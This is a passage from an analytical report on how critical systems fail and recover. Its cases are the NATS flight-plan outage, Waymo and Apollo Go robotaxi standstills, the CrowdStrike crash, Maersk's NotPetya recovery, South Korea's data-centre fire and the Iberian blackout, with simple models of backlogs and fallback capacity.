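The engineers on site each covered 50 to 60 systems and had no detailed knowledge of this one. The specialist was at home because NATS scheduled its engineers around planned maintenance rather than air traffic, and no maintenance was planned for the bank holiday, one of the busiest days of the year for passengers. The specialist first tried to help remotely, then spent an hour and a half getting to Swanwick through heavy traffic.

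Restarting the computers did not help because the faulty plan was still queued in the system that fed them, which removed a plan only after FPRSA-R confirmed receipt. Each time engineers restored the connection, that system resent the plan and FPRSA-R shut down again. The engineers had paused new messages and believed nothing was getting through, so they ruled out a single bad plan and looked for a more complicated fault.

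Frequentis Comsoft had built both systems and understood how they worked together. Its engineers found the fix within about 20 minutes. NATS spent most of the remaining time restarting and testing the system, and a login problem added to the delay. Once running, the system processed the next four hours of flight plans in about nine minutes.

Most of the restoration time therefore went into finding someone who understood the fault. NATS concluded that calling the manufacturer earlier would most likely have shortened the outage. Full processing resumed just under two hours after the actual call. The useful buffer was about as long, so a call in the first few minutes might have avoided most of the disruption. NATS calculated that removing only the specialist's journey would still have put the fix at about 11:23, too late to change the decision to restrict traffic.

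The independent repair share was close to 100 per cent, because telephones, video calls, roads and the manufacturer were all working. In a wider failure, the call that solved the problem might have been impossible, or many customers might have needed the same few engineers at once. Frequentis supplies air traffic systems in about 150 countries, although the faulty part of this software was specific to NATS.

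Repair capacity can also shrink without any new automation. The CAA panel understood that the staff who know how to maintain FPRSA-R and the older system it feeds would have retired by 2030. NATS plans to replace both systems that year, but the target was once 2015. A further delay could leave NATS running the same software with far fewer people able to repair it.

### Safety from keeping aircraft on the ground

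The failure affected over 700,000 passengers, about 300,000 of whom had their flights cancelled. The effects lasted for days because aircraft and crews were in the wrong places. When NATS lifted the last limits on Monday evening, the airspace had spare capacity, but airlines had already cancelled many flights because nobody could tell them when the restrictions would end. At 20:30, Gatwick expected four arrivals an hour instead of the usual 20 or so. Bristol Airport was still dealing with displaced crews and aircraft a week later.

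NATS found no safety incident in the air that resulted from the failure. This was mainly because it could reduce demand. Eurocontrol can give departing flights take-off slots, and it limits how many aircraft enter UK airspace by issuing fewer of them. NATS kept lowering the limit to match what its staff could enter by hand, while exempting individual flights that it could handle safely. In the model's terms, it reduced d, the output people need, towards m, the output of the fallback. This shifted the hardship to passengers at the airports, some of whom could not reach medication they had packed in their suitcases.

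Demand could not fall at once because slots do not affect aircraft already in the air or apply to flights from outside Europe and its neighbouring regions. Staff therefore prioritised data for airborne flights. While traffic fell, controllers still had radar, radio and some usable flight data. If all of these had failed at 08:32, controllers would have had to manage full traffic with very little information or means of communication. Reducing demand is therefore safe only if the buffer lasts until traffic has fallen.

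Some other critical functions have a similar option. NATS compares its restrictions with those on roads and railways, where operators close lanes or limit access to the track when they cannot handle normal traffic safely. Most journeys can wait for a day. A hospital can postpone a hip replacement, but not treatment for a heart attack. An electricity company can disconnect customers to save the rest of the grid, but they still need heating and refrigeration. People can hardly reduce their need for drinking water, and in a war much of the demand on a country's defences depends on the enemy.

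Whether a function can fail safely also depends on how long the failure lasts. Grounding passenger flights for a day strands people, but stopping all freight for months would cause shortages of food and medicine.

The safe response may also have made the weakness easier to overlook. The CAA chooses which new or changed systems to audit mainly on safety grounds, and it did not audit any of the upgrades to FPRSA-R. The panel recommended that the CAA also consider how much traffic could still fly when a system was running on its fallback.

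### Later changes, and the radar fault of July 2025

NATS introduced filters to catch similar flight plans soon after the failure and installed a permanent software fix that September. It also replaced the conference-call system, which had worked poorly during the failure, and began work on rules for when to escalate a fault. Two of the panel's 34 recommendations were still open in late March 2026, awaiting evidence from NATS, according to the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Aviation, Department for Transport* (2026). That June, the CAA's *Addendum* (2026) reported that all 34 were complete or part of continuing policy and practice.

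Some planned changes may not have taken effect. In its earlier progress report, the CAA (2025) used the second category for actions that it had built into new processes but that had yet to produce results. Two of the most relevant recommendations asked NATS only to review its fallback arrangements and its policy on using different software in backups. NATS could complete both without adding a terminal or changing the backup, so their completion is weak evidence that fallback capacity has increased.

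On 30 July 2025, a radar-related fault at Swanwick disrupted flights again. A government source said it lasted about 20 minutes (Newswav, *Air traffic control glitch was caused by radar problem*, 2025), and The Gazette reported more than 150 cancellations (*Radar problem caused air traffic control glitch*, 2025). Ryanair's chief operating officer presented it as a repeat of 2023 (CAPA, *UK NATS confirms technical issue at Swanwick air traffic control centre*), while the transport secretary called it an "isolated event" (Topham, *Air traffic control failure an isolated incident, says UK minister after meeting*, 2025).

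From the evidence NATS has given, the 2025 failure did not show the same weakness. Staff switched to the backup and it worked, so whatever stopped the primary system had not disabled the backup too. This is consistent with NATS's use of different software for radar, but NATS did not give the reason in its statement. As in 2023, NATS reduced traffic to keep it safe, and the disruption lasted much longer than the fault.

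## The robotaxi standstill in San Francisco, December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Jacobs reports in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that more than 130,000 customers had no electricity at the worst point, and that most had it back by midday on Sunday. Traffic lights went dark across the affected area, and driverless taxis run by Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing.

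Unlike the NATS system, the cars' software kept running, but the people it relied on for occasional advice could not keep up. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the standstill looked like an "operational management failure", in which Waymo could not help so many cars at once.

### Cars waiting for an answer

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. If the software's confidence is low, a car may request confirmation from a remote worker before going, and it waits for a reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from the following week, explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days and that they had worked in smaller outages.

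They also worked for the first few hours of this one. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi passenger services in the state, Waymo (2026) reported that signals first went dark at around noon and requests surged at about 5 pm. Replies then slowed, and some cars waited at junctions until they received one. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, so dark signals alone were not too difficult for them.

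Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a stoppage, in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on, in some cases after a remote worker responded. In the rest, Waymo's roadside crews and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and first responders moved two, a spokesperson told KQED (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026). The total number of stops probably overstates the number of blocked junctions, because it includes some ordinary waits in traffic.

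Waymo has not published how long the stops lasted, beyond the two-minute minimum. According to the SFCTA, the county's transport planning authority, Waymo declined to tell a city hearing in March 2026 how long its cars had obstructed traffic. The typical restoration time is therefore unknown, though other people's records give an idea of how long the longest stops lasted.

### Blocked streets and a busy hotline

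Many of those records appear in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed for itself and the city's police, fire and emergency departments. One stationary Waymo held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another held up a public transport vehicle for 41 minutes. At the burning substation, firefighters had to move a Waymo before more crews could get in.

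At 5:32 pm the fire department sent crews to a fire near Grant Avenue and told robotaxi companies to keep their cars away, but a Waymo blocked one of the fire engines. A dispatcher rang the company's hotline for first responders at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later. Between about 3 and 8 pm, dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold. One dispatcher waited on the line for 53 minutes. The emergency number received about 40 per cent more calls than usual that day. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) describes how Mayor Daniel Lurie ended up texting the locations of blocked streets to Waymo's chief executive.

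Waymo said at the March hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed its answers on the hotline. So the event that stopped the cars also slowed the city's main way of getting them moved. In the earlier model's terms, the independent repair share fell as the amount of repair work rose.

Suspending the service did not clear the streets at once. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The largest number occurred between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension. Cars returning to a depot still had to cross dark junctions, and some of Waymo's own facilities had lost power. Unlike the aircraft that NATS kept on the ground, stopped robotaxis can obstruct other traffic. A robotaxi that stops in a junction may be safe for its passenger, but several hundred of them can block the roads that ambulances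 and repair crews need.

### How the backlog grows

If c people are on duty and each request takes one person s minutes, they can answer c/s requests a minute. When requests arrive faster than that, the backlog grows by the difference each minute.

Two months after the blackout, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) put the number of remote staff on duty worldwide at about 70 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one person for every 43 vehicles. The other numbers in this example are assumptions, because Waymo does not publish them. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey) reports that all seven driverless-vehicle companies the office questioned refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help.

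If each request takes two minutes, the 70 staff can answer 35 a minute. Suppose that on an ordinary day all 3,000 cars are driving and each sends a request for help once every five hours. That makes ten requests a minute, which keep 20 people busy on average. If the cars send requests independently, the requests rarely bunch together by much. Even a team of 40 would all be busy at once for only about half an hour a year, so a manager who looked at the record would think 70 was generous.

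Now suppose that a blackout darkens the streets around 800 of the cars, and each of these asks for help after every 20 minutes of driving. Requests rise to 47 a minute, 40 from the blackout and 7 from everywhere else. At first the backlog grows by 12 cars a minute. It eventually levels off, because a car that is already waiting does not send more requests. If w is the number of minutes that a car stands still each time it asks, the backlog is steady when

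800/(20 + w) + 2,200/(300 + w) = 35,

which gives a w of about 9 minutes. About 240 of the 800 cars are then standing still at any moment. If staff take requests in order of arrival, a car in Phoenix, where the lights are working, also waits nine minutes.

Close to the limit, small changes have large effects. If a crowded junction takes three minutes to assess instead of two, w rises from 9 minutes to 28, and about 470 of the 800 cars are standing still. There is good reason to expect some such slowing. Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. He suggests that a poor system for sorting requests could make delays spiral well beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause.

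The timing of the requests seems to have mattered more than their total. Even if all 7,000 crossings had needed a check in the six hours before Waymo suspended its service, requests would have averaged about 20 a minute. Under the assumptions above, the staff could have handled that rate along with requests from other cities. But the requests came in what Waymo called a "concentrated spike".

Waymo's support arrangements suited cars that needed help one at a time, much as manual entry at NATS suited occasional corrections. During the blackout, hundreds of cars running the same software encountered the same problem on the same evening, so their requests for help were no longer independent. Myrna Melgar, who chaired the March hearing, told KQED that Waymo's support was "adequate for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster.

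Better software could make this worse. Suppose improvements halve the number of requests for remote help on ordinary days, and the company halves its remote staff to match. If the cars still request help as often at dark traffic lights, the same blackout would stop each car for 37 minutes instead of 9. Service on ordinary days would be as good as before the cut, so the daily figures would not reveal the problem.

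A larger fleet obstructs the streets more even if staffing keeps pace. With ten times as many cars and ten times as many staff, w stays at 9 minutes, but about 2,400 cars stand still in the same streets. The share of traffic that is automated therefore matters, because stationary cars obstruct everyone else. In 2025 most people in San Francisco could still drive, take a bus or hail a taxi with a driver, at least where the roads were passable.

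### Waymo's changes and the earthquake objection

Waymo's main response was to reduce the number of requests its cars send to remote staff. It can now tell the cars that a region has lost power. Its product director, Chinmay Jain, explained that the cars then don't need to ask staff about dark traffic lights at all (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). An internal alert now also warns the company when such requests suddenly increase. At the hearing, Waymo apologised for its poor communication with the city and said it had improved its staffing for large incidents, but did not say how many people it had added. It had already told the regulator that the event raised no safety or reliability issue that new rules needed to address.

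This is a sensible fix for another blackout. In the example, either cutting the cars' requests by a third or raising the staff from 70 to about 95 is enough to prevent a lasting backlog. The software change costs less and takes effect across the whole fleet. But it removes a human check at junctions where the cars previously requested one, and it covers only a situation Waymo has already seen.

Critics were more worried about situations Waymo's cars had not yet encountered. In the Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman argued that after a failure like this, regulators should demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wanted backup remote operations to be required in case of a catastrophic failure. After an earthquake, the cars might face rubble,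 burst water mains and closed roads as well as dark traffic lights, so an instruction about traffic signals would help only a little.

An earthquake could also take down the phone networks. Smith notes that remote staff could not have reached the cars without wireless communications, although he had not asked Waymo whether it had backup connections. About half of Waymo's remote workers are overseas, which protects them from a disaster in California but does not help if the connection fails. Several companies told Markey's office that a car without timely remote help is often designed to pull over. Losing the network is mostly an inconvenience if the car can do that unaided, but somebody has to go and fetch a car that needs advice to get out of a junction. If all 829 cars had needed fetching in December, crews would have faced 13 times as many retrievals, on streets that the cars themselves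 were blocking.

First responders can move Waymo's current cars manually because the cars have ordinary driving controls. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026) warned that the next generation of robotaxis may not have them. The alliance's members compete with Waymo, so it has an interest in restricting the company, but the city's transport agency raised a similar concern about vehicles that police and firefighters cannot move without a tow truck. Removing the steering wheel would eliminate the last manual fallback, and the number of available tow trucks would then limit how quickly stalled cars could be cleared.

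Waymo's cars have since got stuck for other reasons. In July 2026 some ran out of battery in holiday gridlock and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). In November the company paused its San Francisco service after several cars could not get through flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). That month it also recalled its fleet for a software update, partly because of trouble at junctions where people were directing traffic, as police did in San Francisco during the December 2025 blackout (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). These events suggest that cars with the same software can get stuck together in many ways, and that Waymo discovers some of them only when they happen. They do not show that the fix for dark traffic lights failed.

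### A sudden stop in Wuhan

A robotaxi fleet in China stopped more abruptly on the evening of 31 March 2026, when cars run by Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the technology company Baidu, halted on roads across Wuhan. Police attributed the event to a "system failure", and a traffic officer said it affected at least 100 cars, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Reports from the public began at 8:57 pm, and the authorities sent traffic officers along with Apollo Go staff, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026).

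Passengers in Wuhan also struggled to reach anyone. One man spent nearly two hours in a car that had stopped in the middle of a ring road, with lorries passing on both sides. The City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* describes a video in which his calls to the number on the car's screen cut off automatically. Police reported no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the robotaxis from behind (Wang, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*).

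The cause of the Wuhan failure was still under investigation in the days after it happened. Analysts cited by TechNode (2026) suggested that a fault in cloud communications or in the software had triggered a "safe stop" in many cars at once. If they were right, Wuhan was a common-cause failure that began inside the company's systems, whereas the San Francisco standstill began with a power cut and grew as cars queued for help from remote staff. More remote staff would have helped in San Francisco, but they could have done little in Wuhan if the cars could not move or had lost their connection.

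Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reports that China responded by suspending new robotaxi licences and stopping companies from adding vehicles to their fleets. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved a larger service area for Waymo that August, after commission staff had asked the company to describe its procedures for major disruptions. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, as they had in San Francisco. Commission staff ruled the objection out of scope because another state agency is responsible for whether the cars can operate safely on public roads. From July 2026, a separate state law requires robotaxi companies to connect first responders to a human operator within 30 seconds.

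## Repairing computers by hand: CrowdStrike, Maersk and South Korea's government servers

On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but repairs took days because in many cases someone had to fix each machine in person.

### A correction that crashed machines could not download

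CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, monitors a computer for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and loads early in startup so that it can catch malware that also loads early. A fault in the kernel can crash the whole computer, while a fault in an ordinary program usually closes only that program.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of detection rule that had 21 fields, while Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. For months this did no harm, because every rule of that type accepted anything in the 21st field. When a rule in the July update required a particular value there, Falcon tried to read a 21st value that did not exist, and Windows crashed. The automated tests missed the fault because all 12 test cases also accepted anything in that field. The rules were ordinary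 pattern-matching, separate from Falcon's AI models.

CrowdStrike released new versions of the Falcon software in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It sent detection rules separately, to all customers at once, to protect them quickly against new attacks. Customers who had chosen an older version could therefore still receive the faulty rule.

CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) describes the repair. A restarting computer sometimes downloaded the corrected file before it crashed again, and CrowdStrike recommended using a network cable because it connects faster than wifi. If the computer kept crashing, someone had to start it in a recovery mode and delete the faulty file, or start it from a prepared USB drive. Computers with encrypted disks might also need a recovery key. A company that kept those keys only on a crashed server would have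 had to repair that server first. Criminals circulated fake repair tools and a fake recovery manual that installed malware, so technicians also had to check that their instructions were genuine.

None of these steps is difficult, but if each of the 8.5 million machines had needed 15 minutes of a technician's time, the repair would have taken about 2.1 million hours, or five working days for 53,000 technicians. The true figure was probably lower, because some machines recovered after a restart and CrowdStrike introduced automated methods on 22 July.

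By the evening of 24 July, the number of Windows machines CrowdStrike counted online was back to more than 97 per cent of its level before the update. By 29 July it was about 99 per cent, which is within the normal weekly variation. These percentages include customers' machines that never crashed, so they overstate the progress of the repair. If half the machines had crashed, 97 per cent online would mean that technicians had repaired 94 per cent of the crashed ones, or 88 per cent if a quarter had crashed.

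Restoration time therefore depends heavily on where the software runs. A company that serves an AI model from its own data centres can withdraw a faulty version for every user at once, as long as it still controls those data centres. A model installed on machines in the field is more like Falcon. If a bad update leaves a pump controller or a delivery robot unable to connect, the supplier may have a correction within the hour but be unable to deliver it remotely.

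### Under 1 per cent of computers, most of an airline

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected less than 1 per cent of Windows machines. The damage was disproportionately large because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. Its customers included 298 of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, and 43 of the 50 states, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's hearing record, *An Outage Strikes* (2025). Hospitals cancelled operations, emergency call systems failed, banks had trouble processing transactions and shops closed. The insurer Parametrix estimated the losses at $5.4 billion.

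Delta Air Lines lost about 37,000 Windows machines in the CrowdStrike outage, its lawyer David Boies said in a letter reported by Schlangenstein (2024) in *Delta expects $380 million in lost sales from the CrowdStrike outage*. About 60 per cent of the airline's most important applications, including their backups, ran on Windows with CrowdStrike. If the crashes had struck Windows machines at random, a company with 40,000 of them would have lost fewer than 400, and most of its backups would have kept working. Because the crashes were so concentrated, the worldwide share of machines affected is almost no guide to how many a single company lost.

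Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights. Fortune (2024) reported that Delta cancelled 1,160 on Monday 22 July, while United, JetBlue and American together cancelled fewer than 200, and that Delta was not back to normal until Thursday. Koenig (2024) reported in *Delta still hasn’t totally recovered from the CrowdStrike outage* that Southwest and Alaska Airlines, which did not use CrowdStrike, had relatively few cancellations. Different airlines had bought different security software, so part of the industry kept flying.

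Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, told CNBC that the airline relied on CrowdStrike and Microsoft more heavily than any of its competitors (Alabama Public Radio, 2024). Delta's staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, but this explains only the first part of the delay. The program that matches pilots and flight attendants to flights was running again by Monday, but it could not keep up with the changes that the outage had caused. Delta said that it had enough crew members, but it did not have an accurate record of where they were.

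A backlog like this can outlast the fault by days. Suppose a scheduling program can process 1,000 changes an hour, 10,000 are waiting, and continuing disruption adds 900 an hour. The backlog shrinks by only 100 an hour and takes more than four days to clear. If the disruption added 500 an hour, the backlog would clear in 20 hours. The outage also fell on Delta's busiest weekend of the summer, when more than 90 per cent of seats were sold, so later flights had little room for stranded passengers.

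Southwest had a similar collapse in December 2022 without any faulty update. A winter storm disrupted its flights, its crew-scheduling system fell behind, and it cancelled nearly 17,000 flights in 15 days. Both cases resemble the hysteresis in the network models, where removing the original cause does not restore the system. For a function that depends on up-to-date records, restoration time must include the work of finding out what happened while the computers were down.

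Delta and its suppliers disagree about how much help the airline received. Schlangenstein reports Boies's claim that for the first 65 hours CrowdStrike only pointed Delta to a public website, and that an automated fix it later offered introduced a second bug. CrowdStrike replied that its security chief had been in direct contact with Delta's. CrowdStrike and Microsoft both said Delta had turned down or ignored their offers of help. Extra technicians could have reset servers faster, but they may not have been able to help with the crew records, because that work required people who knew Delta's own systems.

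### Moving containers without a network

CrowdStrike's customers still had their data and programs and only had to delete one file, but the shipping company A.P. Moller-Maersk had to rebuild nearly everything. On 27 June 2017, malware called NotPetya entered Maersk's network through an automatic update to a Ukrainian tax program. NotPetya was built to destroy computers' ability to process data, and it mainly targeted Ukraine.

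Adam Banks, Maersk's technology chief at the time, gave the most detailed account in Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief*. An administrator with rights over the whole network had logged on to the tax program's server the day before, and the malware stole their credentials. It infected 55,000 staff computers within seven minutes. It destroyed 49,000 laptops, about 3,500 of the company's 6,200 servers and around 1,000 of its 1,200 applications. Banks guessed it would have reached only 400 or 500 machines if no administrator had held such wide rights permanently.

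Staff could not have stopped it by hand. Banks recalled in Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Lessons From Maersk’s Former CISO* that shutting down the network took six to eight hours. In the Copenhagen office, 8 of 3,492 computers still worked. The office phones used the same network and had also failed, so Banks sent an assistant to write down phone numbers on paper.

Maersk had no plan for losing all its computers, but cargo kept moving. Employees set up WhatsApp groups within minutes, security chief Andy Powell said in Riviera's *Maersk’s chief information security officer shares how the company changed*. According to Ti Insight, Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said that volume fell by only 20 per cent and that staff handled the rest manually. That would be a fallback capacity of 80 per cent, roughly ten times what NATS managed with flight plans.

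The chairman had an interest in making Maersk look resilient, and a company cannot easily measure its own volume while its computers are down. But a high figure is plausible for a shipping company, because a container ship at sea keeps sailing when the booking system fails, and dock workers can read the number on a container. Customs authorities also helped by letting Maersk move goods through ports without clearance for four weeks and file the paperwork afterwards. Banks credited this for 95 per cent of containers arriving on time. The fallback therefore depended on other organisations that still had working computers and were willing to trust Maersk. If the customs authorities had lost their own systems on the same day, they might have been less able to let unchecked cargo through, or they might have had no choice but to do so.

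### Ten days, four weeks or three months

Snabe said Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, work that would normally take six months. Banks described a slower recovery in Infosecurity Magazine's *Maersk’s Adam Banks Reflects on NotPetya Response and Recovery*. He said staff had built 2,000 laptops by the ninth day, restored all global applications within two weeks and rebuilt all the laptops within four. He later said it took three months for the business to be fully back online. Ten days is probably a fair figure for getting the core of the network running, but not for the whole repair.

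Even four weeks is fast compared with six months, and outside help accounted for most of the difference. Banks said 10,000 people from Deloitte and IBM joined his own 2,000. Deloitte describes a team that grew to just over 130, so his figure is hard to accept unless IBM supplied nearly everyone else. Other companies lent cloud engineers. Maersk also trained sales and support staff to set up PCs from a standard clean copy of Windows, which freed the specialists for harder work.

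Maersk planned to send that copy to its offices on USB sticks but could not find enough in the shops. Instead it sent the files over the networks of Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte to those companies' local offices, where staff copied them onto sticks. The independent repair share was high because Maersk could borrow people and networks that NotPetya had not reached. NotPetya hit about 7,000 companies, but most of the world's IT industry was still working.

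A wider failure would change this. By Banks's figures, Maersk had about one person working on the recovery for every four laptops destroyed. If the 8.5 million machines that crashed in 2024 had needed the same kind of rebuilding, that ratio would have required about two million people, many with broken computers of their own. Training other staff would increase the number of people who could help, since setting up a PC from a clean copy is quick to learn. But rebuilding a company's central systems takes longer to learn, and extra help with laptops would not speed up that work.

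### The copy in Lagos

Before anyone could log on to the rebuilt computers, Maersk needed its Active Directory, the Microsoft system that records a network's users and machines and what each may access. Companies keep copies of the directory on many servers, which update one another, in case one fails. But the connections used for these updates also gave the malware a path to the copies.

One copy survived because a power cut in Lagos had taken the local server offline before the attack. The administrator there removed the hard drive, and Maersk sent its corporate jet to collect them both. Banks estimated that the recovery would have taken up to four weeks longer without the drive. Powell said the offline copy was the only reason Maersk could recover at all.

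Banks's version seems more likely. Maersk's mainframes and main data stores had escaped infection, and its engineers could presumably have built a new directory from scratch. But four more weeks would have mattered, because staff were already working 20-hour days and customs authorities had agreed to accept late paperwork from a company that expected to catch up soon. Whether losing the Lagos copy would have made the failure unrecoverable for Maersk depends on how long those arrangements could have lasted.

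The surviving backups were also hard to use because the index showing where to find the data was on an infected server. Microsoft found a way to decrypt the infected PCs, but only one at a time, which was too slow to be useful. Instead, Banks chose to rebuild them from a clean copy, and thought this saved eight to ten days.

### A file store with no second copy

In South Korea, a fire destroyed hardware as well as software. On 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, one of the government's main data centres, while workers were moving backup batteries away from the servers. The fire burned for about 22 hours and destroyed 96 systems. Operators shut down hundreds more because the cooling had failed. Post office banking, digital identity cards and many applications for official documents stopped working. Relatives had to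 phone crematoria directly to book cremations.

The interior ministry first counted 647 systems offline. It raised the number to 709 almost two weeks later, after engineers recovered the management system that held the full list. As at Maersk, the failure had also taken down the catalogue that people needed for the repair.

Post office banking returned within about two days. The rest came back much more slowly:

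| Time since the fire | Share of systems restored |
|---|---|
| 1 week | Under a fifth |
| 2 weeks | Just over a quarter |
| 4 weeks | More than half |
| 7 weeks | Over 95 per cent |

Many systems on the undamaged floors could not restart without storage or network equipment on the burnt floor. Engineers also had to restore the power supply and clean soot from equipment before switching it on. The ministry prioritised the most widely used services, so the share restored understates how much everyday business the public could do again. The last few per cent may still have mattered a great deal to the officials and citizens who depended on them.

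Civil servants permanently lost the working files they had stored on G-Drive, a shared drive that held 858 terabytes and had no copy outside the building. The government said the drive's large capacity and slow speed had made an outside backup impractical. That may be true of a continuously updated copy, but 858 terabytes fits on about 43 hard disks of 20 terabytes each. A monthly copy stored in another city would have limited the loss to a few weeks' work.

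Officials could still recover some files from their own computers, emails and the separate system that holds formally approved documents. The Ministry of Personnel Management suffered most because it had told its staff to keep all their work on G-Drive. The files that remained missing were mostly drafts, notes and working records. The government could function without them, and nearly all services returned, so it recovered from the failure despite permanently losing some data. The result would have been much worse if the drive had held the only copy of the land register or of pension records.

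The government had already built a backup data centre in Gongju, but it was not yet in service when the fire broke out. A clean copy is useful only if it exists when the failure happens and people can reach it. Maersk had such a copy by accident, while South Korea lacked one for G-Drive despite years of disaster planning.

### Changes since the failures

CrowdStrike now sends new detection rules to a small group of machines first and expands the group only if nothing goes wrong. If the first group had contained 1 per cent of the machines that crashed in July 2024, the fault would have stopped 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. Customers can also decide when and where to accept the rules. But some machines wait longer for protection against a new attack, and a fault that appears only after several days would still reach everyone.

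In September 2024 Microsoft met with security companies to discuss safer updates and moving their software out of the Windows kernel. It has since begun testing a version of Windows that lets their software run outside the kernel. If Falcon had run there, the faulty rule might have stopped only Falcon and left the computer running. The computer would have been less well protected for an hour or two, but it could have downloaded the correction by itself.

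Microsoft also introduced a feature called quick machine recovery in 2025. It lets a computer that repeatedly fails to start go online from recovery mode and download a fix from Microsoft. This could have replaced a great many visits by technicians in July 2024, but it would have been little use to Maersk, whose network was down and whose machines had lost far more than one file. The feature depends on a working internet connection, Microsoft's servers and engineers who have already found the fault. It can therefore speed up repairs after one supplier's mistake, but if a failure also took down networks or cloud services, technicians would have to go from desk to desk again.

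Maersk changed its plans as well as its technology. Before 2017, a single plan covered both restoring computers and carrying on without them, and it made no provision for losing everything. Maersk now has a separate plan for each, so the people who write the second must assume that no computer works. Banks and Powell have both warned other companies that a backup connected to the network is no longer safe. A disconnected backup is harder for malware to reach, but it goes out of date between copies.

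The South Korean government moved some of the destroyed systems to its data centre in Daegu and plans to run its most important systems at two sites at once. A second site would protect those systems against another fire, but not against a faulty update or malware that reached both sites. For that, they would also need a copy that stays disconnected, as the server in Lagos happened to be.

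## The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the electricity grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than a minute and a half, and about 55 million people lost power. Restoring the transmission grid, the high-voltage network that carries power between regions, took almost 12 hours in Portugal and more than 15 in Spain. The blackout is a harder test of recovery than the earlier cases because many of the people doing the repairs had neither electricity nor working telephones, whereas most of those doing repairs in the earlier cases had both.

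### A collapse in 84 seconds

Grid operators have to keep voltage within narrow limits. They do this mainly by controlling reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between the grid and the equipment on it without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage, and producing it raises the voltage. A transmission line can do either, lowering the voltage when it is heavily loaded and raising it when it is lightly loaded (Bialek, *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, 2026).

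In the half hour before the collapse, power and frequency twice swung back and forth across the grid. Spanish and French operators damped the swings, partly by reconnecting ten lines and reducing Spain's exports to France. These steps left many lines carrying less power, so voltages rose, though they stayed within Spain's limits. The Spanish operator had also disconnected some shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, because voltages had dipped during the swings.

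Voltages then began to climb again. Most of the times below come from *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a summary of the official investigation by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltages start rising, and large wind and solar plants begin to reduce output, by about 500 MW in all |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW of generation |
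| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France stops, and the collapse is complete |

Spain's wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to the electricity they generated, whatever the voltage. If a plant absorbed 10 units while generating 100 MW, it absorbed only 5 when its output fell to 50 MW, even if the voltage was already too high. A plant that disconnected absorbed nothing. Each disconnection therefore raised the voltage for the remaining plants, and their protective devices disconnected more of them, in a cascade as defined earlier.

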